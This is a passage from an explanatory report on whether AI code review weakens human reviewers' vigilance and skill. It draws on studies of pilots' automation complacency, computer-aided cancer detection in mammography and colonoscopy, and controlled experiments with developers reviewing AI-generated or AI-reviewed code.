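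Ebbatson found no relationship between pilots' total flying hours and their performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily, with a correlation of 0.44. Ebbatson calculated many such correlations, so some of the weaker ones may be due to chance. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, found a similar pattern when it tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach without automation. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

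Neither study randomly assigned pilots to practise more or less. Long-haul pilots use automation heavily and also fly less often, so the comparison is better evidence about lack of practice than about automation itself. Still, both results suggest that a senior developer's years of experience are a poor guarantee of current skill.

### How regulators responded

Regulators had long limited the time a pilot could go without flying. Casner and colleagues connect the US limits to early research on forgetting, including a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer. After four months without flying, the pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. When Casner and colleagues wrote, US pilots could go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months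 if they wanted to fly by instruments.

Such limits don't help a pilot who flies every week but rarely touches the controls. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to encourage hand-flying in suitable conditions, and its European counterpart gave similar advice. Since 2019, US rules have also required airline pilots to practise some manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings. In non-binding guidance on flightpath management in 2022, the FAA recommended that airlines have a policy on manual flying and train pilots to monitor the automation.

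Some pilots told Ebbatson that they were in a "catch 22" because turning off the automation to practise on real flights increased their workload and the risk of an error, but leaving it on let their skills fade. Developers face a similar choice, because if they review without AI to stay in practice, they may miss a bug that the AI would have caught.

Practice also has to cover a wide enough range of failures. In Casner's study, pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on the planted failures than pilots who had not. The researchers suggest this is because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Drilling developers on a fixed set of well-known bugs could be just as ineffective.

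### Where code review differs from flying

A pilot has to notice a fault while it is happening. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants could miss one by glancing away at the wrong moment. But a bug stays in the pull request, so a developer can take a break, reread the code or run it. Brief lapses therefore matter less in code review, and the decision to stop reading matters more. Reaction time, a common measure in vigilance experiments, would be of little use for studying a developer who can spend an hour reviewing a change.

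Checking the automation is also much easier in a simulator than in code review. Skitka's students could look at a gauge they knew was right. A developer may have to trace a value through several files to check an AI comment, and may reasonably decide it isn't worth the time. A low residual detection rate is therefore weaker evidence of complacency in code review than it was in Skitka's experiment.

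The experiments on attention lasted hours and contained many faults. Developers use the same AI reviewer for months and may go days without seeing a serious bug that it missed. Rarer faults and longer use could make inattention worse than it was in the simulator, but developers also have time to learn where their tool is unreliable.

Airline pilots must regularly prove their skills to an examiner in a simulator, against a published standard. Developers have no equivalent test and no agreed standard for how many bugs a competent reviewer should find.

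## What did computer-aided detection do to doctors' attention and skill?

Reading breast X-rays (mammograms) is a lot like reviewing code. Most of the images are normal, and the few cancers can be faint. Since the late 1990s, radiologists have had software, known as computer-aided detection, that marks suspicious spots. Newer AI systems mark anything that looks like a polyp on the video during a colonoscopy. The doctor still makes the decision, like a developer reading an AI reviewer's comments. Biopsies and later check-ups reveal most of the cancers, so researchers can count how many the doctor and the software missed.

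### Cancers that the software left unmarked

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what happens when the software misses a cancer. The researchers gave 20 British film readers 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks. Half showed cancer, and the researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the software missed. The readers caught so few of these that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard. To find out, they gave the same 60 sets to 19 other readers, who worked without the software.

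| What the software did | Number of cancers | Caught by readers with the software | Caught by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Readers with the software caught about 39% of the 20 cancers that the software missed, which is their residual detection rate. Readers without it caught about 57% of the same cancers. Some of the cancers were very hard to see, and six were probably invisible on the X-rays. When the researchers left those six out, readers with the software still caught fewer of the cancers with no marks (33%, against 54% for readers without it).

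The researchers added the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the software included 12 radiologists and the group without it only 6, so weaker qualifications probably don't explain why the group with the software did worse.

Their expectations may explain part of it. All of them had used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers. This time it missed two-thirds, and nobody had warned them. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. They may have trusted the software about as much as its earlier record justified. Developers could make the same mistake if their AI reviewer did well on one project and they relied on it just as much for a harder one.

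Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing marks may have led some readers to end their search early and others to dismiss something odd they had seen. In an earlier evaluation the software had averaged about two marks per case, so a case with no marks may have seemed especially safe. Readers with the software also raised fewer false alarms on unmarked images of healthy women (6% against 12%), so they had become more reluctant to report cancer. By the signal-detection formula, that reluctance alone would have reduced their detection of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%, but it fell to 21%, so they had probably also become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

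A later experiment avoided the problem of unmatched groups by testing the same ten readers with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, reports that the readers' median detection rate was 39% when the AI missed a cancer and 71% when they worked unaided. Eye-tracking showed that the AI's prompts changed where the readers looked only when the prompts were wrong.

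Both experiments included far more cancers and errors by the detection software than a radiologist would see in ordinary screening. They are good evidence that a missing mark can mislead a trained reader, but they don't reliably measure how often this happens at work.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

A mark on an X-ray only shows the reader where to look, but AI review comments often include a conclusion about what is wrong. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested what radiologists do when such a conclusion is mistaken. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

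| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. The difference between the columns probably exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions will have raised the scores in the first column. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

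In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally with either label. A developer who accepts a bad AI comment might have accepted the same comment from a senior colleague, so a team would need to know how its developers respond to mistaken human comments before blaming the AI.

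Training doesn't remove the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with help from a language model. Doctors who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without them. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

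### Mammography in everyday practice

Results from ordinary American clinics were less dramatic. Of 43 mammography centres in three states, seven adopted computer-aided detection between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists caught 80.4% of cancers before adopting it and 84.0% afterwards, but this difference could easily be chance, as there were only 156 cancers in the period with the software. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Across all 43 centres, overall accuracy was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

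In these centres, extra false alarms were a clearer harm than missed cancers. A larger analysis, covering 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres up to 2006, found a much smaller effect. According to NEJM Clinician, the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 91.9% to 91.4% at centres that adopted the software, and the share of cancers caught did not change.

By then digital images were replacing film. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists read about 496,000 digital mammograms with the software and 130,000 without it. They caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and they correctly cleared almost the same share of healthy women either way. But the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it.

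Comparing each radiologist's own readings with and without the software rules out the explanation that better radiologists avoided it, but they may still have used it for harder images. The result also comes from a subgroup and has a wide margin of error. Even so, it shows how comparing different people can miss a loss that comparing the same people under both conditions might detect.

Averages can also hide a loss, because marks on real cancers can help readers while missing marks can mislead them, and the two effects may cancel out. In the earlier British trial, the software had no significant effect on readers' average performance, but Alberdi and colleagues later found signs in the same data that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. The residual detection rate avoids this problem because it covers only what the AI missed.

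### Gains from newer AI

Newer AI has produced clear benefits in large randomised trials. The MASAI trial in Sweden assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way, by two people. Sánchez reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next and are medicine's nearest equivalent to escaped defects. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than about 18%. By this measure, patients were no worse off with AI, and probably better off. The trial doesn't show whether the radiologists stayed as vigilant, because it measured them and the AI together.

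Colonoscopy trials use a different measure, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each one-percentage-point rise in this rate goes with a 3% lower risk of cancer after a colonoscopy. It also cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 20% and cut the share of missed adenomas by 55%. Most of the extra growths found were tiny.

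It is less clear which doctors benefit. In a Danish trial that Zhang and colleagues describe, AI raised experts' detection rate from 47.3% to 59.9% but did not significantly help less experienced doctors. A more recent Norwegian trial found the reverse. Some studies of routine practice have found no benefit.

AI helps less when its output is hard to check. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked on complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. No one has tested this explanation directly, but some AI comments on code are just as hard to check.

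### Fewer adenomas found on days without AI

Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The AI switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors kept working without it on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the days without AI with those from the three months before it arrived. The 19 doctors were all highly experienced, with an average of almost 28 years in practice.

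Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did on days without AI. The data are consistent with a true fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. A clinic that compared only its days with and without AI would have concluded that AI raised detection by about three percentage points, although detection was no higher than before the clinic adopted AI. Software teams could make the same mistake if they compare reviews with and without AI only after adopting it. If their unassisted reviews have become worse, they will overestimate how much the AI helps.

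*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises several objections that critics have raised. One is that the patients differed. The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how well doctors look, so it can fall if the patients are healthier. After the AI arrived, the patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment for age and sex deals with this reasonably well.

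The analysis doesn't account for why the patients came. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies nearly doubled, and more than a third of them have no recorded reason. If the extra patients were less likely to have adenomas, some of the fall in adenoma detection came from the change in patients rather than from the doctors.

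Another objection is that the researchers had no data on withdrawal times. Doctors do most of their searching while they withdraw the colonoscope, so withdrawal time is equivalent to the time a developer spends reading a pull request. Without that data, nobody can tell whether the doctors were rushing or searching for as long as before and seeing less.

Secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% narrowly missed statistical significance and was close to the relative fall in the main measure. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy held steady, but these were rare, and doctors who search less closely may still notice the more obvious growths.

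The fall was also very uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest. This could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, because three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it, which would be a lapse of attention. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they had AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation in *Endoscopist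 deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it discusses. Doctors may have shifted their effort from watching every frame to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of work with and without it. Replying to them and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their result as a hypothesis to be tested.

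### Detection after AI was taken away

A Norwegian trial came closer to such a test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies during the trial. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

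| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, so neither group got significantly better or worse. The inexperienced doctors' rate looks higher after AI than before, but they also saw older patients in that phase, and the odds ratio adjusts for differences between doctors.

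The trial could still have missed a moderate loss. The lower ends of the two intervals correspond to a fall of about five percentage points in each group, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. A true odds ratio of 0.85, or a fall of about three points, would fit the results of both studies. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to learn much about them individually.

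The Norwegian trial may also have hidden a loss by not counting polyps under 5 mm, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. AI mainly helps doctors find tiny growths, so a doctor who had come to depend on it would probably miss those.

The inexperienced doctors were also still learning. On average, their colonoscopies in the last phase took place about 17 months after those in the first. They might have improved considerably in that time without AI, and a loss of skill could have cancelled out the improvement. The experienced doctors are a better test in this respect, but AI did not help them find more polyps even while they used it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked the tool and used it little. If so, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

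Some other research is reassuring about learners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, and training with AI was associated with better quality measures in later colonoscopies. In a longer study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection rates without AI held up over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes that study as a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over such a long period could have hidden a loss of skill.

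The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the studies measured detection at different times. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI had made doctors search less actively, the habit could have persisted on the Polish doctors' days without AI but worn off after the Norwegian doctors stopped using it. A loss of skill should have lasted longer, so this explanation would make the problem one of attention. However, the studies also differed in their patients, software and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement.

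### A before-during-after test for software

A software team could use the Norwegian design and add occasional days without AI to the middle phase, as in Poland. The team would measure each reviewer's unassisted detection rate before introducing the AI reviewer, on those days without it, and after removing it for several weeks. Each reviewer would serve as their own comparison, so differences in ability between reviewers would matter less.

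| Unassisted detection on days without AI | Unassisted detection after removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Recovers within days | Reviewers had stopped searching actively |
| Falls | Stays low, then improves with practice | Reviewers had lost some skill |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | No loss, or too few bugs to detect one |

Even reviewers in the last row may be relying on the AI while it is on, which would show in their residual detection rate. The categories can overlap, because a rusty skill can also come back quickly.

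The first days after removal are worth examining separately, because a longer-term average can hide a brief lapse. The experienced Norwegian doctors did an average of about 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so a lapse lasting for the first 20 would hardly have affected the total. A software team that reported only a monthly average could likewise miss a week in which its reviewers still waited for the AI's comments after it was removed.

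Patients have the same number of polyps whether or not the clinic uses AI, but an AI reviewer can leave fewer bugs for human reviewers to find. The team therefore can't measure vigilance just by counting the bugs reviewers find, and needs planted bugs or old changes whose faults it already knows.

Removing the AI might also let real bugs through. The team could reduce this risk by keeping the AI running and hiding its comments until the reviewer finishes, but reviewers who knew about this might search less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they merely expected help from AI. A safer approach is to test reviewers on copies of old pull requests and tell them truthfully that no AI will check those reviews.

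Many teams adopted AI review without measuring anything beforehand. They can still remove it for a few weeks and see whether their reviewers get better at finding defects unaided, which would suggest that the reviewers had become less attentive or fallen out of practice. But if detection stays low throughout, the teams won't know whether their reviewers have lost the skill or never had it.

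## What do reviewers miss in experiments when AI is involved?

Researchers have tested software developers too, though in fewer and smaller experiments than those on pilots and doctors. In one experiment, developers started from an AI's review and seem to have added little to what it had found. In others, people checked code that an AI had written, or that the researchers had labelled as AI-written. People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the faults.

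### Starting from an AI's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, to review small programs such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers planted 48 issues in six programs, each with a Java and a Python version. About 14 were functional defects, such as faulty logic. The others, such as duplicated code or a description that didn't match what the code did, made the code harder to maintain.

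Most of the developers reviewed three programs, each under a different condition. In the manual condition, they had only the code. In another, they started with a review by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started with a review that named every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatically generated.

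| | Manual | GPT-4 review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

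GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, but developers who started from one reported no larger a share of those issues than developers who started from nothing. They reported more issues in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2 and the other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6, though the raters' agreement was only modest. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, such as hexadecimal code that used base 8 instead of base 16 in a program that converts numbers.

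### How much the developers added

The formula for joint detection gives a rough residual detection rate:

*h* = (0.50 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.14

So the developers caught about 14% of what GPT-4 missed. When they worked unaided, they caught half of all the planted issues. If they had also caught half of what GPT-4 missed, the total would have been about 71%.

The 14% is unreliable, partly because it combines a median (50%) with a mean (42%), and these can differ a lot when one program contains a single planted issue and another contains seven. *h* would be 5% if the mean share in the final reviews was 45%, and 22% if it was 55%.

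The developers also deleted some of GPT-4's comments, keeping on average 89% of the issues it raised. If they kept the same share of its correct ones, only about 37 of its 42 percentage points remained in the final review. The developers must then have found the other 13 points themselves, which again makes *h* about 22%.

The issues that GPT-4 missed were probably harder for people as well. If unaided developers would have caught only 30% of them (and about 78% of the issues GPT-4 found, to reach 50% overall), then the AI's review reduced detection of the missed issues from 30% to 14%. That is a drop of 16 percentage points, compared with 36 if the baseline is taken to be 50%.

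Chance could matter even more, because each condition had only 24 reviews. In the researchers' statistical model, starting from GPT-4's review barely changed the odds of reporting a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving them to roughly doubling them. At the upper end, *h* would be around 40%. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may have been too small.

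Their published data could give a better answer. Since all three conditions used the same programs, someone could compare how often developers found only the issues that GPT-4 missed, with and without its review. The issues would then be equally difficult on both sides of the comparison, as they were for the students in Skitka's flight simulator.

If the fall in detection is real, it is a lapse of attention, not a loss of skill. Most of these developers worked both with and without AI in the same experiment, and they would not have forgotten how to review code between one program and the next.

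### Crowding around the same lines

Tufano and colleagues attribute the result partly to where the developers searched. The manual reviews together commented on 484 different lines, while those that began with GPT-4's review commented on 371, or 23% fewer. A typical review covered about as much of the program with AI as without it, but the reviews that started from GPT-4's overlapped more. For one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised a total of eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments raised only three such issues.

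Psychologists call this anchoring, which means starting from an initial answer and not moving far enough away from it. Anchoring could undermine the practice of having two people review a risky change. The second reviewer is useful mainly for catching what the first one misses, and will catch less of it if both start from the same AI comments.

Comments are an imperfect record of attention, however, because a developer may have read the whole program and found nothing else worth mentioning. Even the developers who received the complete review added between five and six more issues on average, so they did not simply accept it and stop.

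The developers don't seem to have hurried either. Reviews that began with AI comments took longer on average, though the difference could be due to chance. The developers had to read each comment and check it against the code, which probably used up whatever time the AI saved them.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar drawback in a larger randomised trial, run at Meta in late 2024. The trial tested a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a suggested correction to the code. Reviews took longer when the tool showed its corrections to reviewers, who felt obliged to check them before accepting the change. Meta then collapsed the corrections on the reviewer's screen, and the delay disappeared. In both cases, people put effort into checking the AI's output.

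### Stronger AI reviewers

The researchers used GPT-4, an old model, with a one-sentence prompt. AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. The best one tested by Yang and colleagues caught about 72% of the bugs in their open-source benchmark. If developers caught only 14% of the bugs it missed, they and the AI together would still catch about 76%, though the bugs in the two studies are too different to treat this as a forecast.

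A better AI reviewer could weaken anchoring or strengthen it. It comments on more of the places that matter, so a developer who stays near its comments misses less. But a developer who sees good comments every day has less reason to look elsewhere. The condition with the complete review comes closest to testing this, but it can't show which happens, because that review left no planted issues for the developers to find.

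Later experiments have mostly asked other questions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists several, including one by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted or rejected code revisions labeled as human or AI. Such experiments vary who the reviewer believes wrote the code, not whether an AI has already reviewed it. Yang and colleagues (October 2026) still cite findings like Tufano's as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. We can only guess how large the effect is today until someone repeats Tufano's experiment with a current AI reviewer.

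### When an earlier comment helps

Reviewers don't always anchor on earlier comments. Before AI review was common, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether a colleague's comment distracts the next reviewer. They recruited 85 developers online and gave each a short Java change containing three bugs, two of one type and one of another. Half saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers expected the comment to make developers more likely to find the other matching bug and more likely to miss the different one.

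In one version, the comment pointed out a missing check for an empty ("null") input, a kind of bug reviewers rarely look for. Thirteen of the 21 developers who saw the comment found the second bug of this kind, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't. In the other version, the comment pointed out an unusual case that the code handled incorrectly, a kind of bug reviewers normally look for. Seeing that comment made no significant difference to whether they found another.

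| Bug that the comment concerned | Found the *different* type of bug, with comment | Found the *different* type of bug, without comment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check for an empty input | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Mishandled unusual case | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments remind reviewers to look for a type of bug and don't distract them from other bugs. The evidence for reminding is strong, at least for the unusual type of bug. The evidence against distraction is weaker, because in both rows of the table, developers who saw a comment were less likely to find the other type of bug. Across both versions, 63% of the developers who saw a comment found it, compared with 71% of those who didn't see one. With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of more than 25 percentage points to a gain of about 10.

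This result is compatible with Tufano's. A single comment leaves the rest of a file obviously unreviewed, whereas GPT-4's reviews raised nearly nine issues on average and must have looked complete. Spadini and colleagues also told participants to find as many bugs as possible and ignore style, while developers in Tufano's experiment could fill a review with minor points and feel they had done it properly.

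The type of comment may matter too. A comment like "This input could be empty" describes a kind of mistake that the reviewer can look for elsewhere, while one that only says what is wrong with line 40 gives the reviewer no reason to check other lines. Neither team tested this directly, but it would be easy to test because developers can usually configure how their AI reviewer words its comments.

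### Code with an AI label

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to test whether reviewers look harder at code when they think an AI wrote it. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four short Python files in which some passages were labelled as the work of an AI tool called CodeForgeAI. The tool didn't exist, and people had written all of the code. The same passage carried the label for some participants but not for others, so any difference in how they read it came from the label, not the code.

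Participants looked longer at code labelled as AI-written. The increase was negligible for very short passages, about 5 seconds (33%) for a six-line passage with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points, because long jumps suggest skimming, and found that the label made no difference. By these measures, people read supposedly AI-written code at least as carefully as other code.

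Many of them said that they had reviewed it more thoroughly, and Khojah and colleagues see a gap between that belief and the unchanged length of their eye jumps. The gap may be smaller than it seems, because spending 60% longer on a passage is a kind of thoroughness, and the length of eye jumps is only an indirect sign of how well someone is reading. It is also unclear what people did with the extra time. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 used it in their review, some by looking back and forth to check the code against it.

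The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether anyone found them. The experiment therefore shows that a label can attract attention, but not that this attention helps reviewers catch bugs.

People's stated trust in AI didn't predict how long they spent looking at the code. A test manager who trusted AI-written code more than human code still spent longer on the files labelled as AI-written. Trust did influence what people looked for. Those who trusted AI expected it to get the logic right and checked the style, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. A reviewer who trusts AI could therefore spend a long time on an agent's pull request without checking whether the code works.

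A much larger experiment found no effect of an AI label, but it measured opinions, not eye movements. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which came from Spadini's experiments. A note that the author had used AI did not change the engineers' ratings of the code and its author, or the number of comments they left. The engineers did rate the same code lower when a note described its author as a junior engineer.

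Some of these engineers may not have noticed the AI note in the change description. Others may have looked longer at the code and reached the same verdict. Butler and colleagues don't report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found. They do mention that some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

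### Confident about code with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did measure whether people found the faults. The 36 participants, mostly intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks. In each task they asked a coding agent to write a function, checked the result and handed it over when satisfied. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

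Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Similarly, developers in Tufano's experiment were about equally confident in reviews that contained half of the planted issues and reviews that contained all of them. A team will therefore learn very little about missed bugs by asking reviewers how confident they are.

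Hardly anyone had failed to check at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 tasks:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
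| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would probably not have revealed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero. In the 23 tasks in the second row, participants were active and may well have felt vigilant, but they weren't looking for anything in particular.

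These failures come from both inattention and lack of skill. Reviewers who stop after the compulsory checks have not looked very hard. Seeing a wrong balance on the screen without realising that it is wrong is a problem of skill, much like that of the pilots who noticed an odd instrument reading but couldn't diagnose it. Skill clearly mattered, since beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference.

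Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them rated themselves as more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But the ratings were useful only for comparing a person with themselves, because someone who generally gave high ratings was not necessarily more thorough than someone who gave low ones. The higher ratings are also open to the objection that finding a bug may make people feel they were thorough.

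The same objection applies to time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Part of this difference must be the time they spent repairing the code.

No comparison group checked the same functions believing a person had written them, which limits what the experiment can show about AI. The 39% may be what these programmers would have managed with anyone's code. The rate varied by defect, from 8% in one task to 75% in another. The participants were also supervising an agent that worked for them, which differs somewhat from reviewing a colleague's pull request.

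### One session and many months

These experiments measured how people respond to a comment, a label or an agent's code in a single sitting. They are good at detecting anchoring, which can happen the first time a reviewer opens a file that already has comments. Habituation and complacency usually develop over a long run of good output, but the developers in Tufano's study received at most two AI reviews each.

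Faults were much more common than at work, as in the flight-simulator and mammography experiments. Every program in Tufano's experiment contained at least one planted issue, and participants knew they were taking part in research. Reviewers therefore probably catch a smaller share of faults in everyday work than in these experiments, with or without AI.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. It looks as though a single success was enough to lower their guard again. But the second figure comes from only six people, and participants did about as well overall on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) as on those that came before one (39%). The pattern could easily be due to chance in who got which task.

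The other hint comes from comparing workplaces. Butler and colleagues describe a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers who had not adopted AI rated engineers who had used it as less competent. Reviewers who had adopted AI showed almost no such prejudice, and neither did the Microsoft engineers, 98% of whom used AI to write code. Suspicion of AI-written code may therefore fade as people get used to it, although early adopters may never have been suspicious. If suspicion does fade, the longer looks that Khojah and colleagues recorded could get shorter too, and only measuring the same reviewers repeatedly at work would reveal this.

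## Has human review weakened in working software projects?

By several measures, human review has weakened. People who review coding agents' pull requests now approve more and comment less than they used to, and at one company nearly a third of pull requests now get no human review. But reviewers also have much more code to read, and the code has changed. None of the studies of everyday work has counted the bugs that reviewers missed.

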